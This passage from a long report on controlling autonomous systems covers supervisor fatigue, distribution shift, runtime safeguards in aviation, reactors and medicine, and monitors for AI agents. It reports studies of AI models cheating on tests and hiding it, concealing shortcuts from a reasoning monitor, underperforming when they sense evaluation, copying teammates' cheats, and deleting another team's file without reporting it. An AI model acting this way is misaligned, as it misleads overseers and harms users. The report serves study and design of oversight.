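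Many of these operators failed at poorly designed jobs. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. A plan brings many decisions together while the user still has time to think, and it concerns what the user wants, which they know well. Some users may have rejected plans because they changed their minds, but the rejections show that users are not approving everything automatically.

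Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the more experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble, although the figures do not measure whether they interrupted at the right moments.

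In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) recommends designing for occasional interventions instead of constant monitoring. For example, a driver who sees preschoolers approaching should be able to pause an automatic parking manoeuvre and let the car resume once they have passed. This is more useful than an emergency stop that ends the process. The system should show the operator what they can change, make the change easy to reverse and return to normal by itself. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly recommends making clear what an action will do and whether the user can undo it.

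Operators may also need practice with feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical experiment had one session, about 30 trials and no feedback on the right answers, so people had little opportunity to learn when to trust the AI. When people received explanations from the AI but no feedback, human–AI teams did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). When people received both explanations and feedback, the teams tended to do better (+0.30), though the estimate is uncertain. No study had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies may explain the result.

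Someone supervising a reliable machine gets almost no feedback because it makes few errors to learn from. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and giving supervisors a break or retraining when they miss them. They also recommend rotating staff and keeping reviewers separate from anyone who benefits from approval. These measures cannot help a driver who has half a second to react. They are based on research into other kinds of automation, and their effect on the supervision of agents still needs testing.

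### Whether unused skills decay

A supervisor's skills may decline over time. Margondai and colleagues cite a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies at several medical centres. After several months of routinely using AI, the doctors became less likely to detect adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous, in procedures without it. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed. In other research, people who had relied more on GPS over their lives had poorer spatial memory when navigating without it. People who had written essays with a language model continued to underperform when they later wrote without one.

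Margondai and colleagues call this evidence convergent rather than conclusive, since some of it comes from preprints or from correlations that could run the other way. People relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, which helps a doctor who can retrain for a month but not a pilot who has to take over an aircraft immediately. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that supervisors regularly do the underlying task without AI. In any plan that relies on human supervisors while a system builds up its safety record, the supervisors may be losing the skill that made them useful in the first months.

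## Experiments on learning systems that behave differently after testing

If supervisors miss many of a machine's errors, it matters more that the machine behaves in use as it did in its tests. A machine that follows written rules usually does. For example, an engineer can read an airbag's firing threshold, change it and work out which crashes the change will affect. Developers of a learned system don't write its rules and can't read them in this way. They choose examples and rewards, train the system by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until its outputs score well on them, and then test it to find out what it has learned.

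A Google DeepMind team that studies the internal workings of the company's Gemini models found that most of the models' safety-related behaviour seemed to come from pretraining and from training on sample answers. Later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good results, seemed to matter less. The team had expected a different result, and cautioned that the finding might not hold for other models or future versions of Gemini.

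Developers can also give a language model written rules in plain English, but the model does not follow them as reliably as an airbag's control unit applies a threshold. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and in four models the instructions sometimes increased it. If a weapon left its marked area on 8.5% of its missions, the boundary would hardly count as a limit. Cheating also inflated the test results. Without the warnings, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found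 cheating in all five models it tested on similar tasks, and that most of them would not admit it when asked.

### New surroundings

A system that does well in testing can do worse in use, even if the system itself hasn't changed, because its new inputs differ from the test data. This is called distribution shift. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a neural network on X-rays from two American hospital systems. They then measured how often it scored a patient with pneumonia higher than one without, which guessing would do 50% of the time. The network did so 93.1% of the time on new X-rays from the same two systems, but only 81.5% of the time on X-rays from a third.

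Part of the network's apparent skill probably came from recognising the hospital. About 34% of the X-rays from one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other, and networks could tell the two hospitals apart almost perfectly. Ranking patients by hospital alone would have scored 86.1%. This clue was useless at the third hospital because every patient there came from the same place. Like the classifier that looked for snow behind wolves, the network had learned a pattern that held in its test images but was irrelevant to its task. Testing it on more X-rays from the first two hospitals would have narrowed the statistical bound on its performance there, without showing how it would perform at the third.

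A language model can learn a clue of this kind that indicates whether it is being tested. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes an experiment that used harmful and harmless prompts written in different styles. The models learned to behave safely in test situations and unsafely in realistic ones. Models may act differently when they recognise a test, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance".

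### A reward for the wrong thing

OpenAI's boat-racing program circled for points instead of finishing the race. This is an example of *reward hacking*, which means earning a good score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Developers can penalise such shortcuts in training, but the penalty then becomes part of the objective and can also fail to capture what they intended.

Google came across a case by accident in a training run where a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the reasoning that a model writes before its answer (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). According to Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning during training, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model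 took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

As a rough calculation, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and mentioned 89 of them, and the total then grew by the same 26%. By the end it would take 126 and mention about 80. A monitor reading the reasoning would report a modest improvement, even though unmentioned shortcuts had quadrupled from about 11 to about 46.

In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions, though not necessarily the extra shortcuts. The run was also small and did not feed into any released model, so the percentages may not apply to Gemini. But the effect has appeared elsewhere. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in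 which models under strong training pressure kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid it. It also cites an experiment in which models learned to conceal cheating even though the penalty applied only to their final actions. Keeping penalties away from the reasoning may therefore protect it only partly. Training a model to hide its cheating is a serious mistake for designers who rely on a runtime monitor, because it removes the evidence of violations while leaving the rule in place.

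Finished models differ greatly in how often they take shortcuts. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures cheating by 20 models across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The table combines figures from the tracker with others from the same test, reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

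| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Presumably none of these companies wanted its agents to delete other people's files. The spread in cheating rates is encouraging for design-time control because it suggests that developers' choices can reduce cheating by a large factor. But it is hard to predict how often a model cheats from who developed it, since Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Averages can also mislead, because a model that cheated in one in five runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would also score 0.8%. For a business whose work resembled that scenario, the model would be much less reliable than its ranking suggests.

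A carelessly written grading script can change how a model behaves outside the task being graded. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom describe Anthropic's 2025 finding that models which learned to exploit flaws in its coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated situations.

### Agents that behave well alone

Vaid's own work covers 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test. Correct code failed that test, so an agent could pass only by violating its instructions and writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

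When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's code, labelled accepted or rejected. The results below come from several experiments, so they are only roughly comparable.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents, working alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a statement that code passing the tests is accepted | 33% |
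| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |

Testing these agents one at a time would have underestimated by a factor of 13 how often they cheated in a team where a cheat had been accepted. The models' weights, the numbers set in training, were the same in both cases. Vaid suggests two explanations. Acceptance may act as permission, which would explain why changing only the label on a cheat changed how many agents copied it. The record also supplies a method, because it contains code that passes a test no honest solution can pass. That would explain why a third of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that the reviewer had rejected. The reviewer kept nearly all the cheats out of the product, approving only 1 of 172, but it left the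 rejected code where other agents could read it.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One planted cheater raised the share of cheating agents to 11% in the next round and 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

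These rates do not predict how often agents cheat at work, because every task contained a fault that made honest success impossible, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Cheating also varies by model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, planted an approved cheat in a software project and ran Anthropic's Claude Code 200 times. Claude Code never copied the cheat, but it never removed the cheat either. Vaid also cites an experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so which model cheats more may depend on the setting.

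Signs of the problem also appear outside such experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports a case among agents that shared their work. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes another incident, in which unwanted behaviour seems to have spread between agents through a message board. How much the board contributed is unclear, because agents probably found it only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

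Certifying a component does not certify the system that contains it. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) reviewed 262 papers on validating AI agents and other autonomous systems. They trace the difficulty of validating these systems to assumptions behind ordinary software testing, in which testers usually check each part and then a limited set of interactions between parts. Agents often fail because of how the model, its memory, its tools, its users and other agents work together over many steps. Mirto and colleagues therefore want evidence about whole sequences of actions in realistic conditions.

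Designers can also make changes at the system level. In Vaid's experiments, deleting the sentence about acceptance cut cheating among agents with an empty record from 44% to 6%. Warnings from honest agents also helped. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But when the warning came after the cheat had been accepted into the record, 82% of agents still cheated. Hiding rejected code from other agents would also be sensible, though it might deprive them of useful lessons from honest failures. All of these remedies depend on someone having tested the team, and testers cannot try every combination of teammates, tools and shared records.

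### Learning after release

A system that keeps learning after deployment may stop behaving as it did when it was certified, even if its surroundings stay the same. In the 2023 paper *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo further on a popular collection of harmless instructions, which were not meant to make it less safe. An AI judge gave its worst rating to 5.5% of the model's answers to harmful requests before this training and to 31.8% afterwards. Newer models may resist this better, but a customer who adapts a tested model to local work cannot assume that its behaviour outside that work is unchanged.

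Agents can also learn while their weights stay fixed, because they carry earlier text forward in a conversation, in notes or in a shared record. Vaid took agents that had seen an accepted cheat and gave them a new problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem also had an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's written notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32%. Starting each task with a fresh agent may therefore remove much of what agents learn in use, both good and bad.

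There is little research on how a system's behaviour changes over time. In Mirto and colleagues' review, 105 of the 262 papers mainly concerned behaviour on set tasks, and only 14 mainly concerned whether a system stays valid as its memory, software and workplace change. These counts don't measure the quality of the research, but a certifier looking for established methods would find few.

### Assurance of the organisation as well as the product

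In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, regulators examine the organisation behind a product as well as the product itself. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developers need the same scrutiny. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Google DeepMind had published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend).

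DeepMind reasoned that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it were as stealthy as the most skilled humans and understood its own situation well enough to exploit it. Tests suggested that Gemini lacked these abilities. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the argument. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model performed poorly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. DeepMind had also not shown that the model was trying its best on the tests.

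The reviewers then looked for cases of severe harm that required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after it deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes. In both cases, one accepted change made through a privileged channel was enough to cause the harm. Testing the model's abilities would not show whether a company checks such changes, limits how widely they spread or can reverse them quickly. Barrett and colleagues therefore want evidence about the developer's processes and organisation as well as about the product.

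The safety case had other gaps that matter for design-time control. It was unclear whether it covered only the model or also the model's memory, tools and safeguards. It did not specify whether "internal deployment" meant use by a research team or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also did not specify what would make it expire, even though it relied on the model lacking certain abilities and Google was working to improve some of them.

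This criticism is limited because the reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, set out to show that the system was unsafe, and could not tell whether the company had used the document in any release decision. DeepMind may have done the missing analyses without publishing them. A good process can also fail, as it did when officials approved the Belgrade target. But when a company decides who may change a system, who can halt it and who is told about failures, it exercises a kind of control that product tests do not measure.

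### Freezing, retesting and approving changes in advance

Developers can prevent a model from learning in the field by releasing it with fixed weights, so that the version in use is the version that passed testing. This rules out the kind of change that Qi and colleagues produced, and makes failures easier to reproduce and investigate. Fixed weights do not prevent distribution shift, because the hospital's patients and scanners keep changing. They can also leave an agent's behaviour free to change, as in Vaid's experiments, where all of the models had fixed weights. To freeze an agent's behaviour more fully, designers would also have to fix its instructions, tools, memory and access to other agents' work, and much of its usefulness may depend on those.

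A developer who changes a model can retest each version. Results from an earlier version are a weak substitute. Gray Swan's reports on Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon are dated only six days apart, but the measured rates of cheating differ by more than half. Retesting every version is slow, so companies test less often. At DeepMind, according to Barrett and colleagues, a model that stays below an alert threshold also counts as evidence for models developed before the next regular round of tests. This is reasonable if abilities grow steadily and the threshold leaves enough room, but a sudden improvement could go unnoticed until the next round.

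The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, offers a third option. A manufacturer normally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a *predetermined change control plan*, the agency reviews certain future changes along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make them without another review. According to Mirto and colleagues, the FDA's guidance on these plans is final, but its broader guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime is still a draft.

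The guidance asks for three documents:

- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, whether software or people will carry them out, and whether they will apply to every device or vary from site to site.
- **Modification protocol:** how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against criteria set beforehand, and release the update and inform users.
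- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change and of the changes together, and how the protocol keeps the risks under control.

For example, the manufacturer of pneumonia-detection software might plan to retrain it for new brands of X-ray scanner. The protocol could require testing the new version on images from hospitals that supplied no training data, with a minimum detection rate at each hospital. That would catch the weakness that Zech and colleagues found. If the new version missed the minimum, the manufacturer would have to keep it out of use. McFarland left open the possibility of reviewing a weapon's learning process only once. A change control plan is similar, but it also requires a test of each result. A later section covers how international texts treat weapons that learn in real time.

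Like any specification, the plan covers only what someone thought of, described and knew how to test. A change that gives the device a new intended use needs a new review. The plan governs changes the manufacturer makes to the device, so it may not apply when the patients change but the software does not. Somebody has to notice any resulting drop in accuracy, for instance by comparing the software's findings with later diagnoses. A system that adjusts itself after every patient leaves no time to test one version before the next replaces it. Two devices that each follow an approved plan may still work badly together.

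These limits are manageable for software that looks for one disease in one kind of image, because the manufacturer can define a good result and collect examples of it. A general-purpose agent has a much wider range of uses. Its developer could promise to test every update for reward hacking before release, but could not list the tasks customers will give the agent next year or the other agents whose work it will read.

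## The record of automatic safeguards in bounded settings

When engineers cannot foresee everything a complicated machine will have to do, they often attach a much simpler safeguard that takes over when a measurement nears a dangerous value. Some of these safeguards have acted without human approval for decades, so they have a record to examine.

### How a safeguard takes over

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) divides such a system into parts. The *primary controller* does the work, and may be a person, ordinary software or a neural network. A runtime monitor measures the system's state and checks each of the primary controller's commands. Safe commands pass through unchanged, and a *backup controller* replaces or alters unsafe ones. Engineers verify the monitor and the backup, but do not have to verify the primary controller to the same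 standard.

Setting the monitor's limit takes some care. Suppose a car is heading for a wall at speed v, the wall is a distance d away, and the brakes can slow the car at a rate a. The car has not crashed as long as d is above zero, but a monitor that waited for zero would be useless. Stopping takes a distance of v²/(2a), so the monitor has to maintain

d ≥ v²/(2a).

If a is 8 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop. If it is only 20 metres from the wall, it can no longer avoid a crash. A car at the same spot travelling half as fast needs just over 6 metres, so it can stop in time. The states that satisfy the inequality form a *safe set*. From any state in this set, the backup controller can keep the car from ever crashing. The monitor must act before the car leaves the set, with a margin for delays. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing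 LLM Fallibility* (2026) states the same requirement for systems built on language models, where the monitor must switch early enough for the fallback to work.

Engineers can calculate the safe set in advance for a car and a wall, but the set for an aircraft above mountains is too complicated. The monitor instead keeps simulating the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current position and takes over when the simulated path comes too close to the ground.

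The *Simplex architecture* is the version of this design that switches outright from one controller to the other. *Certified Control* (2021) describes two controllers running in parallel. One performs well but may contain neural networks that nobody can verify, while engineers build the other with conservative methods. The second only has to keep the system safe, which is usually much easier than making it perform well. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this separating capability from authority, because the learned controller proposes actions but may carry them out only while the monitor allows it. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can change the primary controller without verifying the safeguard again. This removes much of the difficulty that software updates cause for mileage tests.

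*Shielding* applies the idea to systems that learn by trial and error. A filter between the learner and the machine blocks or alters unsafe actions, including during training, when the learner tries many bad ones. Some filters choose the safe command closest to the one requested, so that a car slows gently instead of braking as hard as it can. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes the use of such filters on the VISTA F-16 fighter jet.

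The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model behind it. On ice, the car's deceleration, a, might fall to 2 metres per second squared, and the car would need 100 metres to stop. A monitor that still assumed 8 would brake as designed, but only when 25 metres remained, which would be too late. Hobbs and colleagues therefore treat the safeguard as extra protection, not as a substitute for some confidence in the primary controller.

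### Ground collision avoidance

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice told the pilot to pull up, and an instructor in another aircraft radioed three times. The instructor knew what was wrong but could not move the controls. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

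Auto GCAS compares the path of a simulated recovery with a digital map of the terrain. If that path would hit the ground, it levels the wings and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, then returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the terrain. It contains no machine learning, according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023). This simple, transparent program backs up the pilot, a complicated primary controller whose workings nobody can inspect.

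Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 F-16s and 13 pilots saved. Both organisations helped develop the system. What counts as a save is also open to dispute. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports three F-22 incidents, all of which the Air Force Safety Center counts as saves, while Lockheed Martin counts only one. In one of the disputed cases, the software only sounded an alert, and the pilot recovered without further help. A count of saves also leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. Still, it is hard to explain how an unconscious pilot survived a steep dive without crediting the system.

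Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure. By the zero-failure formula, the failure rate is below about 0.18% per recovery, at 95% confidence, for the kinds of dive that the pilots tested. The often-quoted figure of 98% is the share of past ground collisions that the designers expected the system to prevent.

Its designers ranked preventing collisions last of their three main requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and one pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to do so. To find out what pilots would tolerate, the developers had them fly towards the ground at many angles and pull up when they felt they had to. Pilots generally did so with about 1.5 seconds to spare. The developers set the system to act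 later, with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

This late timing seems to have worked. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms did the most to earn their trust. Earlier systems only warned the pilot, which produced false alarms and could not help a pilot who was unconscious or disoriented. Lyons and colleagues also worry that pilots who trust the system too much may fly more recklessly.

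Auto GCAS does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. In these cases it leaves the aircraft to the pilot. Its good record therefore depends partly on having a competent person on board to handle everything outside its narrow task. An uncrewed aircraft would need some other fallback.

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic safeguard with a much worse design. Its MCAS software was meant to push the nose down when the aircraft was climbing too steeply, but each activation relied on one airflow-angle sensor without checking the aircraft's second one. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, the sensor gave false readings, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. MCAS was a simple program with a measurable hazard, but it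 was still unsafe because a false reading could trigger a dangerous response and Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manuals.

### Reactor protection

A nuclear reactor's protection system measures quantities such as neutron flux, pressure and temperature through several separate channels. In many designs, if two out of four channels exceed a limit, control rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds. Because the system requires two channels, one bad sensor can't trigger a shutdown or prevent one, which guards against the kind of single-sensor failure that brought down the 737 MAX.

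British and German reactor designers have long worked on the assumption that operators will do nothing useful in the first 30 minutes of an accident. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to cool itself for 72 hours without operators or outside power. These periods give people time to understand what has happened before they must act. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the reactor correctly shut itself down and started emergency cooling automatically, but operators misread their instruments and cut the cooling back, which caused part of the core to melt.

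At Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, the automatic shutdown also worked, and all three running reactors stopped when the earthquake struck. But a reactor still produces roughly 7% of its full heat just after shutdown, so it needs continued cooling to stay safe, and the tsunami flooded the generators that powered the cooling. Unit 1 had a backup cooling system that could run without pumps. Its control logic was designed to close the valves if a pipe broke, which is the safe response to a leak, and it treated a loss of electrical power as a sign of a break. When the batteries flooded, the logic signaled the valves to close even though no pipe had broken, and the reactor lost most of its remaining cooling.

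### Implantable defibrillators

An implantable defibrillator monitors the heart and delivers a shock when it detects a dangerously fast rhythm. The patient may already be unconscious and can die within minutes, so nobody could approve each shock. The MADIT-II trial, published in 2002, followed 1,232 people whose hearts had been badly weakened by a heart attack. Over an average of 20 months, 19.8% of those receiving standard treatment alone died, compared with 14.2% of those who also had a defibrillator, or about one death prevented for every 18 devices.

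In the same trial, 11.5% of patients with a defibrillator had at least one shock they didn't need. These shocks are painful and frightening, and they usually happen because the device misidentifies a harmless fast rhythm as a deadly one. In 2012 the MADIT-RIT trial compared the usual settings, which started treatment at 170 beats a minute, with a limit of 200. With the higher limit, unneeded treatment fell from 20% of patients to 4% and deaths fell from 6.6% to 3.2%, even though waiting longer or requiring a faster heartbeat before treatment appears to trade safety for comfort. The device did what its designers intended, but the original limit had been wrong for years, and it took a trial with 1,500 patients to establish this.

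The wires that connect an implanted defibrillator to the heart can also fail. In October 2007 Medtronic stopped selling one such wire, the Sprint Fidelis lead, which doctors had implanted in about 268,000 people. Some leads had fractured, and the defibrillators misread the electrical noise as a racing heart and repeatedly shocked patients who didn't need it. Patients could not have prevented these shocks by supervising the device. Medtronic and doctors found the fault by comparing reports from many patients, and the company later released software that looks for signs of a fracture and alerts the patient.

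### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina long before a person notices loss of sight. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system permitted to detect this damage without a clinician interpreting the images. A clinic assistant photographs the eyes, and the software recommends either seeing a specialist or testing again in a year. If the photographs are too poor to judge, it prompts the assistant to retake them or refer the patient.

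The pivotal trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The software detected 87.2% of those with more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others (its specificity). If 100 of every 1,000 people screened had more than mild disease, the software would detect 87 of them, miss 13 and refer 84 other people unnecessarily.

The field results are mixed. When Google tried a similar system in clinics in Thailand, the software rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images, often because nurses had taken them in poor light. Refusing to judge a bad image is cautious, but some patients then had to travel to a distant hospital unnecessarily. A later Thai study of nearly 8,000 patients had better results. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases with a specificity of 95.4%, and specialists reviewed its decisions.

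### What these settings have in common

| Safeguard | What it measures | Preset response | Limits on the setting | Who still watches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Recovery path against a terrain map | Roll upright and pull up | Mapped ground, known aircraft | The pilot and test engineers |
| Reactor protection | Neutron flux, pressure, temperature | Stop the reaction, start cooling | One plant of fixed design | Control-room staff and regulators |
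| Defibrillator | Heart rhythm | Deliver a shock | One organ | Doctors and the manufacturer |
| Eye screening | Signs of disease in a photograph | Refer to a specialist | One disease, specified cameras and patients | Clinics and specialists |

The first three safeguards are much simpler than the pilot, reactor or heart they guard. Eye screening relies on neural networks, with no simpler device checking their diagnosis. This is tolerable because the disease usually develops slowly, so a missed patient may be caught at the next annual test, and an unnecessary referral means only an extra trip and some worry. A fighter jet's safeguard must be right within a second, with no later test to catch a mistake, so it is much more important that it be simple enough to verify.

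In all four cases people still monitor the fleet as a whole, even where they cannot supervise each decision. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* describes adjustments made after 2010 to Auto GCAS's predictions and altitude margins to widen its protection and reduce unwanted recoveries. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the squadron that had tested the system was still testing fixes for problems found in the field in 2016. People are better suited to this work than to constant vigilance because they have time to do it, and because data from thousands of devices can make obvious a fault that nobody could see in one.

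### Safeguards for AI agents

Some AI systems already meet these conditions. In Blocksworld, a toy problem about stacking blocks, a language model can write plans for a robot and a conventional program can check them. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* explains that the robot then carries out only valid plans, however many invalid ones the model proposes. The rules are complete, the checker is simple, and rejecting a plan does no harm.

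Agents that handle email, files and payments are further from this ideal. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that nobody can list all their possible failures at design time, and that no single layer of enforcement can make them safe. A safeguard does not need such a list, though. Auto GCAS works the same way whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted, because each of these failures brings the aircraft closer to the ground. But designers have no measurement comparable to altitude that would show that an agent is about to send the wrong email.

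One candidate is whether someone can undo the action. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the tools that agents use into five classes, from those that only read information to those whose effects nobody can reverse. An action counts as fully reversible only if there is a complete record of the earlier state, the user or agent already has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. In the paper's draft list of 536 tools, 115 fall into the least reversible class. This measurement is much less settled than altitude, though. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with an AI's help, only 75 matched the draft, and 67 came out as harder to reverse.

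Waghmare and Sufi also replayed recorded agent runs through a monitor that asks for approval when an action may be hard to undo. In all 29 runs where they could link a successful attack to a particular action, the monitor would have paused at that action. A simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes data would have done so in 18. The monitor caught the other 11 because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak. But in 1,209 harmless runs, it would have asked for approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites another study in which generic rules fired on 29.3% of harmless runs. Pilots would have switched off Auto GCAS at a far lower rate of needless interventions. The monitor also relies on a human reviewer to answer its requests, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment let most of the dangerous commands through.

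A monitor could request approval less often if it could reliably undo mistakes. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) finds that most safeguards for agents detect or block bad actions, and that repairing the damage remains the harder problem. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes rollback among an agent's basic components, but lists runtime monitoring among the open challenges. Even with files, recovery was imperfect in Waghmare and Sufi's tests. Restoring a saved copy removed the agent's mistake along with any work a colleague had done since. Merging the versions preserved the colleague's work if the two had edited separate paragraphs, but someone had to resolve overlapping edits. Saving copies in advance would have removed only one of the 1,904 approval requests, because few of the recorded actions were suitable for this method.

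Some actions cannot be reversed. If an agent publishes a customer's medical records, deleting the page does not make its readers forget them. In terms of the car and the wall, such an action has no braking distance, because the system leaves the safe set as soon as it acts. A driverless car's minimal risk manoeuvre can end a journey and a weapon's self-destruct timer can end a search, but neither can undo a collision or a strike. The monitor must therefore hold the action before it happens, which is safe only if waiting does little harm. An email to a customer, for example, can usually wait an hour while someone checks it. Where waiting is also dangerous, designers can still reduce the possible damage by giving the agent access to fewer records or a smaller budget.

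## The safety record of driverless cars

A driverless taxi has to keep making decisions in traffic its designers don't control, usually with nobody on board who could take over. It can't wait an hour for someone to check every doubtful action. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, the largest test so far of design-time control in an open environment.

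### How much design a driver replaces

Carmakers already have a rule for trading operator control against design. ISO 26262, the international standard on failures of electronics in road vehicles, rates each hazard on three scales, as Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*:

- **Severity** runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, injuries that a person may not survive.
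- **Exposure** runs from E1 to E4 and rates how likely the car is to be in a situation where the hazard matters.
- **Controllability** runs from C0 to C3 and rates how easily the driver can prevent the harm. At C3, preventing it is difficult or impossible.

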